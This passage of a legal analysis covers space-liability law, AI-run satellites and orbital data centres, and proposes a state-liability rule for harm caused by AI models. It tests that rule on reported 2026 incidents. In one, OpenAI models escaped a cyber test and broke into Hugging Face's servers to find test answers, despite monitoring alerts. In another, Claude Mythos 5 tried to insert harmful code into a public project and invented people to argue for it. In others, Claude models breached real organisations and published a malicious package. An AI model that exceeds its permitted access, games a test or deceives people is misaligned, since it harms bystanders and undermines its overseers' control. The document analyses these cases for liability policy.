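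The evidence on inspection is weaker. The United States and Britain joined the Liability Convention in 1973 but passed their first laws on licensing private space activities in 1984 and 1986. France waited until 2008, although Arianespace had been selling launches since 1980. If liability alone were enough to produce licensing laws, they should have come sooner. Perry notes that national space legislation gained momentum in the 1980s as more countries took up space activities, which suggests that the growth of the industry mattered more. But France could already control Arianespace through its space agency and its agreements with the company, so the lack of a statute before 2008 doesn't show a lack of oversight.

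Governments have reasons besides liability to inspect space companies. The Outer Space Treaty requires them to authorise and supervise private operators, and a failed rocket could fall on their own people. Under the Space Industry Act 2018, the British regulator's first duty is to protect the public. States also license airlines, even though they haven't agreed to pay for every crash abroad.

Liability has probably influenced what regulators examine. The FAA cannot set the insurance requirement for a launch until the company has supplied the data needed to estimate the damage it could cause. Rocket Factory Augsburg may not launch from Shetland until the British government has made any arrangements with other countries that it considers necessary. A regulator concerned only with safety in Shetland would have less reason to require those arrangements.

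The treaty appears to have given governments a financial reason to examine risks to foreigners as well as to their own citizens, but they would almost certainly have licensed rockets without it.

### Do caps and guarantees subsidise risk?

A launch company pays for its insurance but not for the government's promise to cover claims above the insured amount. Critics call this a subsidy, and in the ordinary sense it is one, because taxpayers take on a risk that the company would otherwise have to insure or bear. The subsidy's value is harder to determine.

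The FAA's definition of maximum probable loss allows a rough estimate of the average cost to taxpayers. If the required insurance covers every loss with at least a one in ten million chance of occurring, the chance of a larger loss is below one in ten million. Even if every such loss used up the whole $4 billion federal layer, the average cost to taxpayers would be under $400 per launch. The estimate does not hold if the maximum probable loss is above $500 million, since the company need not insure the amount above that.

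The estimate also depends on the FAA's model. GAO's 2012 report urged the agency to update how it assessed the government's risk. If the true chance of exceeding the insurance were one in 10,000, the average cost could reach $400,000 a launch. That is a thousand times the first figure, though still modest compared with the tens of millions of dollars a large rocket costs.

It is not possible to tell from experience which figure is closer. No government is publicly known to have paid anything under the American, British or French guarantees. In Satellite News' *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* (2004), McCartan, of the Aerospace Industries Association, said that no American commercial launch had ever failed catastrophically. But even if each launch had a one in 10,000 chance of failing that way, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of no such failure in a thousand launches.

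McCartan also said that the industry would probably "wither" unless government shared some of the risk with business. That prediction sounds exaggerated if the promise costs taxpayers only $400 a launch. It is more plausible if investors fear a single loss that would destroy the company, or if insurers would charge far more than the average cost to cover such extreme losses. McCartan spoke for companies that benefit from the promise, so the claim needs better evidence than an industry forecast.

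Governments also justify limiting companies' liability by pointing to other countries that do the same. One argument for the British bill, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Space Industry (Indemnities) Bill* (2024), was that France and the United States limit liability or provide a guarantee. A country trying to attract launches can reasonably worry about this, but the comparison gives each government a reason to match the most generous terms. Limiting liability is also not enough to create an industry. The British rocket company Orbex closed in early 2026 after failing to raise money, even though the regulator's policy was already to limit every operator's liability.

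There is little direct evidence that the guarantees make companies careless. A company that loses a rocket also loses customers, and perhaps its licence. Bankruptcy limits what a small company can lose even without a legal cap. A rich company gains more from the cap, because it could otherwise have to pay a claim far larger than its insurance.

The new British rules for satellites are easier to criticise. An operator whose limit falls to £0 will owe the government nothing for an ordinary accident, however large. It can qualify partly by completing security assessments, which may reduce the risk of hijacking, and partly by showing how it learns about sustainability, which may do little to reduce risk. A discount for carrying enough fuel to leave orbit, or for a record of responding to collision warnings, would give operators a better reason to be careful. The UK Space Agency will consider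 other criteria for late 2027 or early 2028.

Charging for the guarantee would deal with the subsidy more directly. The agency is exploring a "Space Re", modelled on British schemes for flood and terrorism insurance, but has not promised to support one. If satellite operators paid into a common fund according to their risk, taxpayers could pay only when the fund ran out. The price would be hard to set because there has not yet been a large claim to base it on.

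## AI on satellites and in orbital data centres, where the treaty already applies

The Liability Convention, as written, covers a satellite steered by AI. Its definition of a space object includes component parts, and Chatzipanagiotis (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, counts software as one of them. If a software error makes the satellite crash and cause damage in another country, the launching State owes compensation, as it would if an engineer had made the mistake. AI makes more of a difference when the damage occurs in orbit, because the claimant then has to prove fault.

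### A collision that no person chose

In a hypothetical case, a company in country A operates 2,000 internet satellites. Its collision-avoidance software was trained on past warnings and fires the thrusters without human approval. The software moves a satellite away from a dead rocket stage and into the path of a $200 million weather satellite that country B launched. The collision destroys both satellites, and nobody at the company sees the warning until the next morning.

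B must show that the collision was due to the fault of A or of persons for whom A is responsible. Software is not a person, so B has to find somebody who made a mistake. Long's *Artificial Intelligence and State Responsibility under the Outer Space Treaty* (2018) raises the possibility that AI could negate the fault rule, and Taylor Wessing's *AI in orbit* describes a "near-total erosion" of fault in space. "Near-total" is an exaggeration, because people still built the software, tested it and gave it control of the thrusters.

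Chatzipanagiotis lists mistakes that B could look for. The company may have trained the software on too little data, or never tested it together with the satellite's other systems. It may have skipped an update or left its staff no way to intervene. Adding a person to approve each manoeuvre would not necessarily help, because a controller who has 20 seconds to accept the software's recommendation hardly makes a choice. Chatzipanagiotis compares this with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic control system left pilots too little time to react.

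B must then connect the mistake to the collision. Chatzipanagiotis thinks B may fail to do so, because the company may be unable to foresee what a self-learning system will do. Whether B fails depends on how precisely the company has to foresee the result. Someone who lets an untrained dog off its lead beside a cycle path can't predict which cyclist will fall, but can predict that one might. A company that hands 2,000 satellites to poorly tested software can foresee a collision in the same way. The objection is much stronger if the company tested the software well and the collision arose from a situation nobody had thought of.

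If the company bought the software from a developer in country C and the developer made the mistake, B could prove who was careless and still have no claim under the Convention. A is responsible for its own operator, but perhaps not for a foreign supplier. C is not a launching State because it took no part in the launch.

The International Institute of Space Law's working group report *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) suggests that the fault in such a case might lie in the programming, testing or deployment, and not in the behaviour of the state or of people for whom it is responsible. But people do the programming and testing, so B needs to know which state is responsible for them.

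Chatzipanagiotis also proposes comparing the software with a human. A would be at fault if a reasonable person operating an ordinary satellite would most likely have avoided the collision. B would then not have to explain how the software reached its decision, which even its developers may be unable to do. Chatzipanagiotis treats this test as a minimum, because it would be too lenient for software that outperforms people and makes no sense for tasks that no person could do.

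A careful operator could also have to pay under this comparison. If the software causes two collisions where human controllers would have caused ten, the company was right to use it. But if a person would have avoided one of those two, A is at fault for that collision. That may be fair to B, but it comes close to liability without fault.

### Three rules for the same collision

Lawyers could keep the present rule and look for fault in how the company deployed and supervised its software. Governments could instead presume fault unless A proves that the company took proper care, or make A absolutely liable. The table shows when the choice would matter.

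| What happened | Claimant proves fault | Presumption of fault | Absolute liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company skipped its tests, and B can prove it | A pays | A pays | A pays |
| The company skipped its tests, but B cannot prove it | B bears the loss | A pays | A pays |
| The company tested properly and can show it | B bears the loss | B bears the loss | A pays |

A presumption changes the result only where evidence is missing, and AI makes that problem worse. The company has the training data, the test results and the satellite's logs, and a presumption would give it a strong reason to keep and produce them.

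The working group notes that the Convention has no clause reversing the burden of proof. But Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" to each other's interests, and Chatzipanagiotis, citing a commentary, takes this to mean that states must prove they did everything possible to prevent the harm. A tribunal would probably hesitate to use that general duty to rewrite Article III of the Convention, which makes a state liable only if the damage is due to fault.

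Chatzipanagiotis opposes absolute liability for damage in orbit for the usual reason that both states involved chose to take part in spaceflight. AI does not weaken that reason, since the other state's satellite may be running similar software.

A presumption is therefore the best of the three, but it needs a standard that a careful company can meet. *Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li, 2025) proposes classifying AI systems by how much control people keep, with stricter safety standards for the more independent ones. Chatzipanagiotis considers treaty amendments unrealistic and would start with non-binding standards, leaving insurance to fill many of the gaps. That may not work well in crowded orbits, where, according to the National Law Review, insurers are already limiting or excluding cover because of collision risk.

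Li would also weaken the rule for damage on the ground. Once certification standards for AI exist, a launching State would be absolutely liable only if nobody had properly certified the software. If the software had been properly certified, the victim would have to show that the system had breached a standard of care. Li argues that states have less control over AI than they had over early rockets, and that claimants can now find out more about accidents.

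Neither reason is convincing. The Convention already makes states pay for accidents they could not control. Companies and regulators publish more about failed launches than they once did, but a dairy farmer still can't examine the data used to train a satellite's software. A certificate would show that somebody had approved the software, but it would not compensate the farmer for a damaged roof.

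### Does the developer's country answer for the software?

C may have a duty under another treaty, even though it launched nothing. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their "national activities in outer space". Stefan-Michael Wedenig argues in McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* that writing software for satellites is one of these activities.

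Under this argument, work done on the ground can be an activity in outer space if it is primarily and intentionally directed there, and that work is "national" to the country with jurisdiction and control over the developer. Wedenig adds that only this country can effectively provide the authorization and supervision that Article VI requires.

The institute's working group, which included Wedenig, could not agree on which state is responsible. One member thought the developer's state could be, while others preferred the state that deploys, controls and operates the satellite. The report also sets out the argument that AI is a component like a camera or a solar panel. On this view, the developer's state would not be expected to supervise the satellite, just as Japan is not expected to supervise a satellite that carries a Japanese lens.

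Comparing an AI developer to a lens maker works if the developer sells its software and never changes it again. It works less well if the developer sends the satellite new software every week, because a lens maker cannot change a lens in orbit. The operator's state should remain responsible in both cases, and the developer's state should share that responsibility only if the developer keeps the ability to change the software in orbit.

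Wedenig's reasoning covers specialized AI intended for space. A general-purpose model that drafts letters, writes code and occasionally plans a satellite manoeuvre is not primarily directed at outer space, so Article VI would probably not apply to its developer's country.

Even if Wedenig is right, B would still have to show that C had broken an obligation, for example by failing to supervise the developer. Li also points out that the treaty has no detailed procedure for claims or compensation.

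Li proposes redefining "launching State" to include states that procure or control the AI that runs a space object, and also private companies. B could then claim against C or the developer.

Treating a country as a launching state because its company wrote a satellite's software would be a large change. The working group's report quotes a Japanese paper from the negotiations, which interpreted an American proposal on what it means to procure a launch. The paper held that manufacturing a space object, or giving technical help with it, was not enough by itself. A country whose company only wrote the software has an even weaker link to the launch.

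The new definition could also make C pay for accidents that had nothing to do with software. If a fuel tank corroded and fell on a foreign school, C would be absolutely liable as a launching State because its company had written the navigation program. Li's proposal would be fairer if it made C liable only for damage the AI caused. A could achieve much of this without a new treaty by refusing to license a satellite until the foreign developer agreed to indemnify A.

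States may sometimes suspend or leave a treaty when circumstances have fundamentally changed. *The Liability of the Launching State Under the Outer Space Treaty* (Wedenig, 2025) concludes that highly advanced AI could be such a change. Tribunals very rarely accept this argument. If one accepted it here, people the Convention protects on the ground, such as a dairy farmer, would lose a clear right to compensation because fault had become hard to prove in orbit.

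### A licence for a million data centres

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX applied to launch up to one million satellites as an "Orbital Data Center system", according to an FCC notice (2026). The satellites would carry computers for AI, run on solar power and shed heat by radiating it into space, as SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) explains. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November.

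The system is called Starmind. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at an altitude of 500 to 1,002 km (Szondy 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, half of them by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040 (Neenan 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). If it had only half in orbit at the 2038 deadline, it would have to launch nearly 700 satellites a day for the following two years.

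The licence is therefore a poor guide to how many data centres will fly. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, mentions the problems of radiation damage to chips, getting rid of heat, and the cost of launches and repairs. It also describes Project Suncatcher, a Google study of a similar idea.

The FCC conditions reported in CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* cover radio spectrum, interference and deadlines, but not what AI models on the satellites may do. SpaceX has merged with the AI developer xAI, according to JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), so one company could train a model, launch the computer and run the model on it.

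If one of these satellites were launched from Texas and fell on a foreign town, the United States would owe compensation without proof of fault, whether or not the onboard computer was running an AI model.

### When the model does the harm

Now suppose a satellite stays in orbit and works normally, and a water company in Poland uses a model running on it to set the chlorine dose. The model recommends ten times the right amount. Forty people go to hospital, and the chlorine ruins $2 million worth of pumps. The injuries and ruined pumps are clearly damage under the Convention, but Poland would struggle to show that a space object caused them.

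Poland can argue that Article II does not require a crash or an impact. The injuries followed a wrong answer from the satellite's computer. That computer is part of the satellite, and so is its software if Chatzipanagiotis is right. The Convention's concern for victims also favours a broad reading. Scholars have long debated whether a space object can be intangible, mainly with regard to navigation satellites, and the working group's report notes that new technologies have revived the debate.

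The United States can reply that the model was not a component in the relevant sense, because a satellite needs its steering software to fly but does not need a customer's chlorine program. The International Bar Association's *In orbit* also points out that the space treaties were designed for physical damage, not for the losses most likely to arise from running a data centre. That point is weaker here, because the pumps and the patients were physically harmed.

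The better American argument is that being in space had nothing to do with the accident, since the same model would have given the same answer from a data centre in Ohio. States accepted absolute liability because of the dangers spaceflight poses to people on the ground, which do not include a wrong chlorine dose.

The broad reading would also produce arbitrary results. A cloud company may send one request to a satellite and the next to a data centre on the ground, depending on which is less busy. If both answers led to people being poisoned, the United States would be absolutely liable under the Convention for the first but not the second. The Polish company might never learn which computer had produced the answer. And if carrying out a calculation is enough to make a launching State liable, relaying a message might be too, so a State could owe compensation because its communications satellite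 transmitted a doctor's mistaken prescription.

The narrow reading is therefore more convincing, except possibly when radiation damages a chip and changes a correct dose into a lethal one. That error comes from a hazard of space, so Poland would have a much better case that the satellite caused the harm. It would still need the satellite's records to prove that the chip failed, not the model.

Muhammad Rabeet Ali, a researcher at the University of London, proposes new rules for orbital data centres in an October 2026 paper, *The Cloud Above the Clouds*. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026), more than 14,000 active satellites are in orbit, so the full Starmind system would multiply that number by about 70. Ali warns of "orbital regulatory arbitrage", in which choosing where to register a satellite determines which law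 governs the data on it.

Ali would require a genuine link between a satellite and the state that registers it. This would make it harder for a company to choose a state for its lenient data laws. It would help the Polish patients less, because liability under the Convention depends on the launch, not on registration.

Ali also proposes a compensation fund that covers more than physical damage. It could compensate a business that loses its files when a satellite fails, a loss the Convention may not cover. But if the fund also paid for a model's mistakes, it would have the same flaw as the broad reading of the Convention, because the patients' compensation would depend on whether the computer that miscalculated their chlorine was in orbit or on the ground.

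## Three AI incidents of 2026 judged by a launching-state rule

A liability rule written for AI could cover the Polish patients wherever the computer was, because it would treat the model, rather than the spacecraft, as the hazard. Its drafters would first have to decide which state pays. The Liability Convention identifies that state by its link to a space launch, but AI models are not launched into space.

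Li would treat states that procure or control AI as launching States, but only when the AI runs space objects. Nobody appears to have published a complete launching-state test for AI in general, so this report constructs one by adapting the Convention's four links between a state and a launch. Under this test, a state with an equivalent link to a harmful AI model is a *host State*.

### Finding a launch

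A company trains a model and runs it. It may also publish the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model.

The three incidents examined here all happened during tests, so defining a launch as a model's public release, which looks like the natural equivalent, would exclude them. Mexico faced a similar problem when a Starship exploded on a test stand in 2025, because SpaceX was not trying to launch it.

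A better definition counts as a launch each run of a model, including runs during training, and each publication of its weights. A model stored on a disk is like a rocket in a hangar. Once the model is running and can use a computer, it may reach people who never agreed to deal with it.

Companies run their models constantly, so the rule needs a limit. Otherwise the United States would owe compensation whenever an American chatbot gave someone in France a bad recipe. One sensible limit would be to cover only harm to third parties, such as the customers of a water company that relied on a model, and leave users to seek compensation under their contracts with the AI company.

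| Link to the model | Closest link in the Convention | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is incorporated in the state | Launching | A company can choose where to register |
| Training took place there | Territory or facility | The developer may not disclose the place |
| The model runs there | Territory or facility | One run can use computers in several countries |
| The weights went online from there | Territory or facility | The state may have had no say |
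| The state commissioned the use | Procuring the launch | Ordinary purchases might also count |

Incorporation is usually the easiest link to prove. Most lawyers attribute a company's space launch to its home state under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. AI has no equivalent treaty, and a new one would have to explicitly attribute a company's runs and mistakes to its home state.

The training link would make it harder for companies to choose a lenient or poor host State. Kerrest thought that rockets had a "lock" against this because they flew from the territory of powerful countries. Training a frontier model requires a very large data centre, which has a similar effect. If a developer registered on a small island but trained its model elsewhere, the country with the data centre would also be liable.

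The commissioning link should cover a government that orders a particular task and sets its conditions. If it also covered a ministry that subscribes to a chatbot to draft letters, nearly every state would become a host State of every popular model.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into computers. It had switched off some safeguards and meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got out. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company never meant to release did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

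The United States would be a host State because OpenAI is an American company. OpenAI does not say in its report which countries it trained or ran the models in, so there could be other host States.

The models also used other people's computers. One was a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud company based in New York, according to the Israeli business news site CTech. If the workspace had been in Finland, a territory link that counted any computer the models used would have made Finland a host State just because a foreign model had broken into a computer there. The rule should therefore count only computers that the operator chose to use.

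If an AI rule kept the Convention's exclusion of the launching state's nationals, Hugging Face itself would have no claim under it and would have to sue OpenAI in an American court. French entrepreneurs founded the company in New York, and it is generally regarded as American. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) gives its name as Hugging Face Inc. Its French founders would not give it a claim, because the International Court of Justice held in the Barcelona Traction case of 1970 that Belgium could not claim for Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company.

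Some of the other victims may have been foreign. OpenAI (2026) said in updates to its first public statement that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, but it did not give the owners' nationalities. A German account holder who had suffered damage, for example, could ask Germany to bring a claim.

The exclusion would matter much more for AI than for space debris. Debris falls on whoever is underneath, but a model trying to complete a task accesses the computers that hold what the task requires. Many of those computers belong to American companies, as do many of the leading models.

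### A British test of an American model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In late July, AISI gave several models a security exercise with their developers' misuse filters turned off. Unlike OpenAI, it had deliberately given the models internet access.

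AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a publicly used software project and invented people to argue for it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the project as myNetwork. The developer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

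Britain would be the clearest host State in any of the three incidents, although it trained neither model. A government body ordered the test, set the conditions and ran it, so there would be no argument about whether a private company's conduct counted as Britain's. The United States would also be a host State, because American companies developed the models.

If the code had got through and done $10 million in damage to a hospital in Chile, joint and several liability would have let Chile demand the whole sum from the United States, even though Britain had decided to open the internet connection. That would have been hard on the United States, but its company had supplied the model and let AISI switch off the filters. The two governments could agree in advance on how to divide the cost, as China and the United States did for satellite launches.

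Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old Turkish student at the University of Texas at Dallas, raised the alarm, according to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026). Turkey could claim for him because the right to claim depends on his nationality, not his address. Reuters could not reach the project's developer, whose nationality is not public.

GitHub, which hosted the project, is an American company owned by Microsoft. It is less clear whether the United States could claim from Britain for GitHub's costs. The Convention excludes nationals of "that launching State", which could mean only the state facing the claim or every state that took part in the launch. Under the second reading, each new host State's nationals would lose the rule's protection. An AI rule should bar victims only from claiming against their own state. Britain would then owe compensation for GitHub's loss and could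 ask the United States to bear part of it.

### Claude in the wrong companies' systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own security tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. All three happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

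In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In the second, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. It used what it obtained there to get further into that company's systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it worked out that the target was real.

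Anthropic's later assessment added a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The United States would again be a host State, since Anthropic is based in San Francisco. Israel might be another if the test environment counts as a facility. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* describes Irregular as Israeli. But Irregular (2025) issued its funding announcement from San Francisco, and SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) gives its former name as Pattern Labs Inc., which suggests an American company. A victim's government could claim from the United States without settling this, and leave the United States and Israel to argue about Israel's share.

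Anthropic did not name the victims (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell how many of them the nationality rule would exclude.

| Question | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI's test | Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which host States? | United States | United Kingdom and United States | United States, perhaps Israel |
| Is the victim a national of one? | Hugging Face, yes; some account holders, unknown | GitHub, yes; Demir, no; the developer, unknown | Unknown |
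| Is the loss "damage" under the 1972 definition? | Doubtful | No | Doubtful, but likelier for deleted records |
| Bystander or fellow developer? | Bystander, though arguable | Bystanders | The security company was a bystander; others unknown |
| What proved the origin? | Credentials that both companies had found | AISI's own monitoring | Anthropic's test records |
| How long did that take? | Nine days from the first break-in | Three days from the first action | About three months for the oldest of the first three cases, seven for the fourth |

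None of the three incidents, therefore, would certainly give rise to a claim between states. The nationality rule excludes Hugging Face, the people in the AISI case lost nothing that a tribunal could easily value, and the victims in the Anthropic case are anonymous.

### Is a hacked server damaged?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the company's response work much as Canada listed its own after Cosmos 954. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, brought in outside investigators and began replacing other credentials as a precaution. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

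Hugging Face would need an argument like Canada's about contaminated land, because none of its equipment was physically broken. A server that an intruder has controlled still works, but its owner can't safely use it until it is clean. Rebuilding the server is then like removing a radioactive fragment from a lake, while replacing credentials that may never have been stolen is closer to flying a survey over clean ground.

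The difference could determine most of a claim's value. Suppose a foreign company in the same position spent $150,000 on rebuilding servers, $250,000 on investigators and $100,000 on precautions. A tribunal that paid only for repairs would award $150,000, while one that also paid for reasonable investigation and precautions would award all $500,000.

The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the breach as direct harm to property. This classification would not help much in a legal claim, because AI generated the entry's text and the OECD says the database does not represent its official views.

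One company harmed by Anthropic's model has a better claim under the Convention. According to the later assessment, Opus 4.7 downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. If data are property, the deletion fits the words "loss of property" because it takes something away from the owner. Copying is harder to fit because the company still has its files but has lost control over who else can read them.

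Demir lost time and briefly doubted his own judgment, which is not damage under any likely definition. The Convention provides no compensation for a near miss, and an AI rule should probably do the same, because governments would otherwise have to put a price on every failed attack.

An AI rule should keep the 1972 Convention's list of deaths, injuries and property losses and add deleted or corrupted data. It should also cover the reasonable cost of finding out what a model did and restoring the systems it entered. For copied data, the rule could cover measurable costs, such as those of warning 20,000 customers and replacing their passwords. Governments have already written preventive costs into a definition of damage, in the 1997 changes to the Vienna Convention on nuclear damage.

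The rule should not cover indirect losses. If an attack took a popular platform offline for two days, thousands of businesses that depended on it might each lose a few hundred dollars, and governments could not sensibly negotiate over every one of those losses.

### Bystanders and fellow developers

Whether the Convention applies fault or absolute liability depends on where the damage occurs, which is easy to apply because a tribunal can usually tell whether something happened in orbit. That test doesn't work for AI, because an AI developer and an unrelated business, such as a dairy, may rent space in the same data centre.

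The boundary exists because satellite operators expose each other to similar risks, and that reason is easier to transfer to AI. An AI rule could therefore require proof of fault when one frontier AI developer's model harms another developer's models or the systems used to train and test them. Developers would be absolutely liable for harm to anyone else.

Hugging Face is a borderline case because it works in AI and the models went there to look for material related to their test. But hosting datasets did not expose OpenAI to a similar risk. Hugging Face should count as a bystander, since a rule that treated every AI business as a participant would soon exclude a large part of the economy from that status. It could even exclude a bakery that uses an AI agent to order flour, though the bakery has not joined a dangerous venture with OpenAI.

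If Hugging Face were a foreign company and counted as a fellow developer, its government would have strong evidence of fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw models reach the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity linked to the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that models had taken over a shared internal service. It made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the models reached the internet again the next day.

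Neither government had evidence like this about the 2009 satellite collision. But the claimant would have it only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

Fault would be harder to establish in the tests with Irregular. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. After further analysis, it concluded that Mythos 5 had discounted considerable evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been reckless. A claimant could blame Irregular's network, Anthropic's failure to check it, or the way Anthropic trained the model. If only Irregular was at fault, the claimant would also need to know which state is responsible for Irregular. Under absolute liability, a bystander would not need to settle any of these questions.

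A serious objection to giving businesses that benefit is that a company can choose a decent password, whereas a farmer can't stop a fuel tank from falling on the roof. Anthropic says its models got into the organisations' systems with basic methods, in some cases just by exploiting weak passwords. Because the Convention's defence is narrow, a careless company would usually still recover everything.

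A business that had ignored a known security flaw should receive less compensation, but that doesn't justify making it prove the developer's fault, because the developer holds the records of the test. It is fair to ask the business for its own security records. The reduction should be modest, or every claim would turn into a dispute about the business's security.

### How anyone knew whose model it was

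Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. When it announced the incident on 16 July, it still did not know which model had attacked it, or whether that model was available only through a company or had published weights.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to examine their own tests, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack. The company had also found an OpenAI server name and the same outside account in its own investigation.

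In AISI's test, the tester identified the model as soon as it noticed the problem. Demir had no way to identify the model and thought he was arguing with a human until AISI contacted him.

The delay was much longer in Irregular's tests. The oldest of the first three cases dates from April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. Three days later, it told the organisations it could reach. Neither of the two it reached at first had noticed anything. Its first search missed the January case, which Anthropic found in August. It then ran a wider search of about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

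The Convention's deadline would work well when damage is discovered late, because the year for claiming starts only once the government knows of the damage or reasonably should. Anthropic's seven-month delay in finding the January intrusion would therefore not have shortened the victim's time to claim.

But a deadline doesn't help a victim who never learns of the harm. Copied data, unlike a fallen tank, may leave no visible trace, and the best evidence is on the developer's computers. The Convention does not require a launching State to tell victims what its object did. An AI rule would need to include that duty and a duty to keep test records for several years. If a developer had destroyed its records, a tribunal could presume that its model caused the harm, provided the victim had some other evidence linking the model to it.

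### A model altered after publication

In all three incidents, a company or government body still controlled the model and had records of what the model had done. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't control the copies other people run and has no records of what those copies do.

Suppose a South Korean company trains a model and publishes its weights through an American website. A group in Brazil retrains the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A year later, a criminal uses the altered version to shut down the refrigeration in a Portuguese warehouse, and $9 million worth of fish spoils.

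Three of the five questions are easier here than in the real incidents. The spoiled fish are damaged property even under the 1972 definition, the warehouse's owner is a bystander, and Portugal is not a host State. The hard parts are deciding who should pay and proving which model caused the damage.

A literal copy of the Convention would make South Korea liable for as long as anyone could run the model, just as Britain remained a launching State of BSB-1A after a buyer took it over in orbit. Neither the alteration nor the crime would change that, since a hijacking does not excuse a launching State.

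A good argument for this is that publishing weights, like lift-off, cannot be reversed, and it is the last point at which South Korea could have insisted on tests or refused permission. Absolute liability exists for dangers that remain even when everyone has been careful, and published weights may pose such a danger. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing hazardous material from the training data of published protein models worked as a safeguard, but that retraining might undo it.

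The comparison with a satellite fails once a model's weights are released. A satellite has one owner at a time, so Belgium can refuse to approve a sale unless the buyer's state promises an indemnity. The South Korean company has no buyer to bargain with, and thousands of strangers may download the weights on the first day. A satellite also comes down only once, whereas copies of a model can cause damage in fifty countries for decades, which would leave South Korea with a liability that nobody could estimate or insure.

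The rule should therefore add Brazil, the state where the alteration took place. South Korea would remain liable unless it could show that the dangerous ability came from the retraining. If the original model could already have shut down the warehouse once its refusals were gone, Portugal could claim from either state. If the Brazilian group had taught it how to attack refrigeration systems, only Brazil would be liable. Both states should remain liable if the original training and the retraining each contributed to the ability.

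A tribunal could test this by having experts run the South Korean model to see what it could do, since the original weights would still be public. No such test is possible with a crashed satellite. The experts would also need a copy of the altered version, which the criminal might have deleted.

The United States should not be liable merely because the weights went online from an American server. India knew that it was launching a rocket when it carried the SpaceBees, whereas a website such as Hugging Face hosts models from all over the world, and a literal reading of the rule would make its home state liable for every one of them. Hosting should count as launching only if the website's operator altered the model or had a legal duty to remove it.

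Proving the model's origin is the hardest part. If the criminal ran the model on a private computer, no developer has a record of the attack, and Portugal may never learn whether the model came from South Korea, China or France. Police might seize the computer, but a rule can't depend on that. A fund paid for by every state whose developers publish powerful weights could compensate the warehouse without proof of origin. Unlike under launching-state liability, states would pay for a shared risk rather than for damage traced to their own model.

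### Which treaty rules to keep

| Rule in the Liability Convention | Use for AI |
|---|---|
| A victim can claim the full sum from any liable state | Keep |
| The deadline waits until the claimant could know the facts | Keep |
| Bystanders need not prove fault | Keep, with a reduction for ignoring known security flaws |
| A launch makes a state liable | Redraft to cover runs, tests and published weights |
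| Damage means injury or property loss | Redraft to include data and the cost of restoring systems |
| Fault matters only away from the earth's surface | Replace with a test based on the victim's own activity |
| A state's own nationals cannot claim | Keep between states, but require equal rights at home |
| Providing the territory or facility is enough | Keep for training and for computers the operator chose; drop for websites and hacked computers |
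| The original state stays liable whatever happens later | Fails for published weights that someone has given new dangerous abilities |

Domestic law is needed to cover the nationals whom the treaty excludes. Removing the exclusion from the treaty would achieve little, because the United States would then have to present Hugging Face's claim to itself. Britain's spaceflight rules are a better model, because they let people in the United Kingdom claim from the operator without proving fault.

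An AI treaty could require every host State to pass a similar law. Hugging Face could then sue OpenAI in an American court and would have to prove only what the models did and how much it cost. OpenAI has already admitted what the models did, so the case would mostly be about the amount of compensation.

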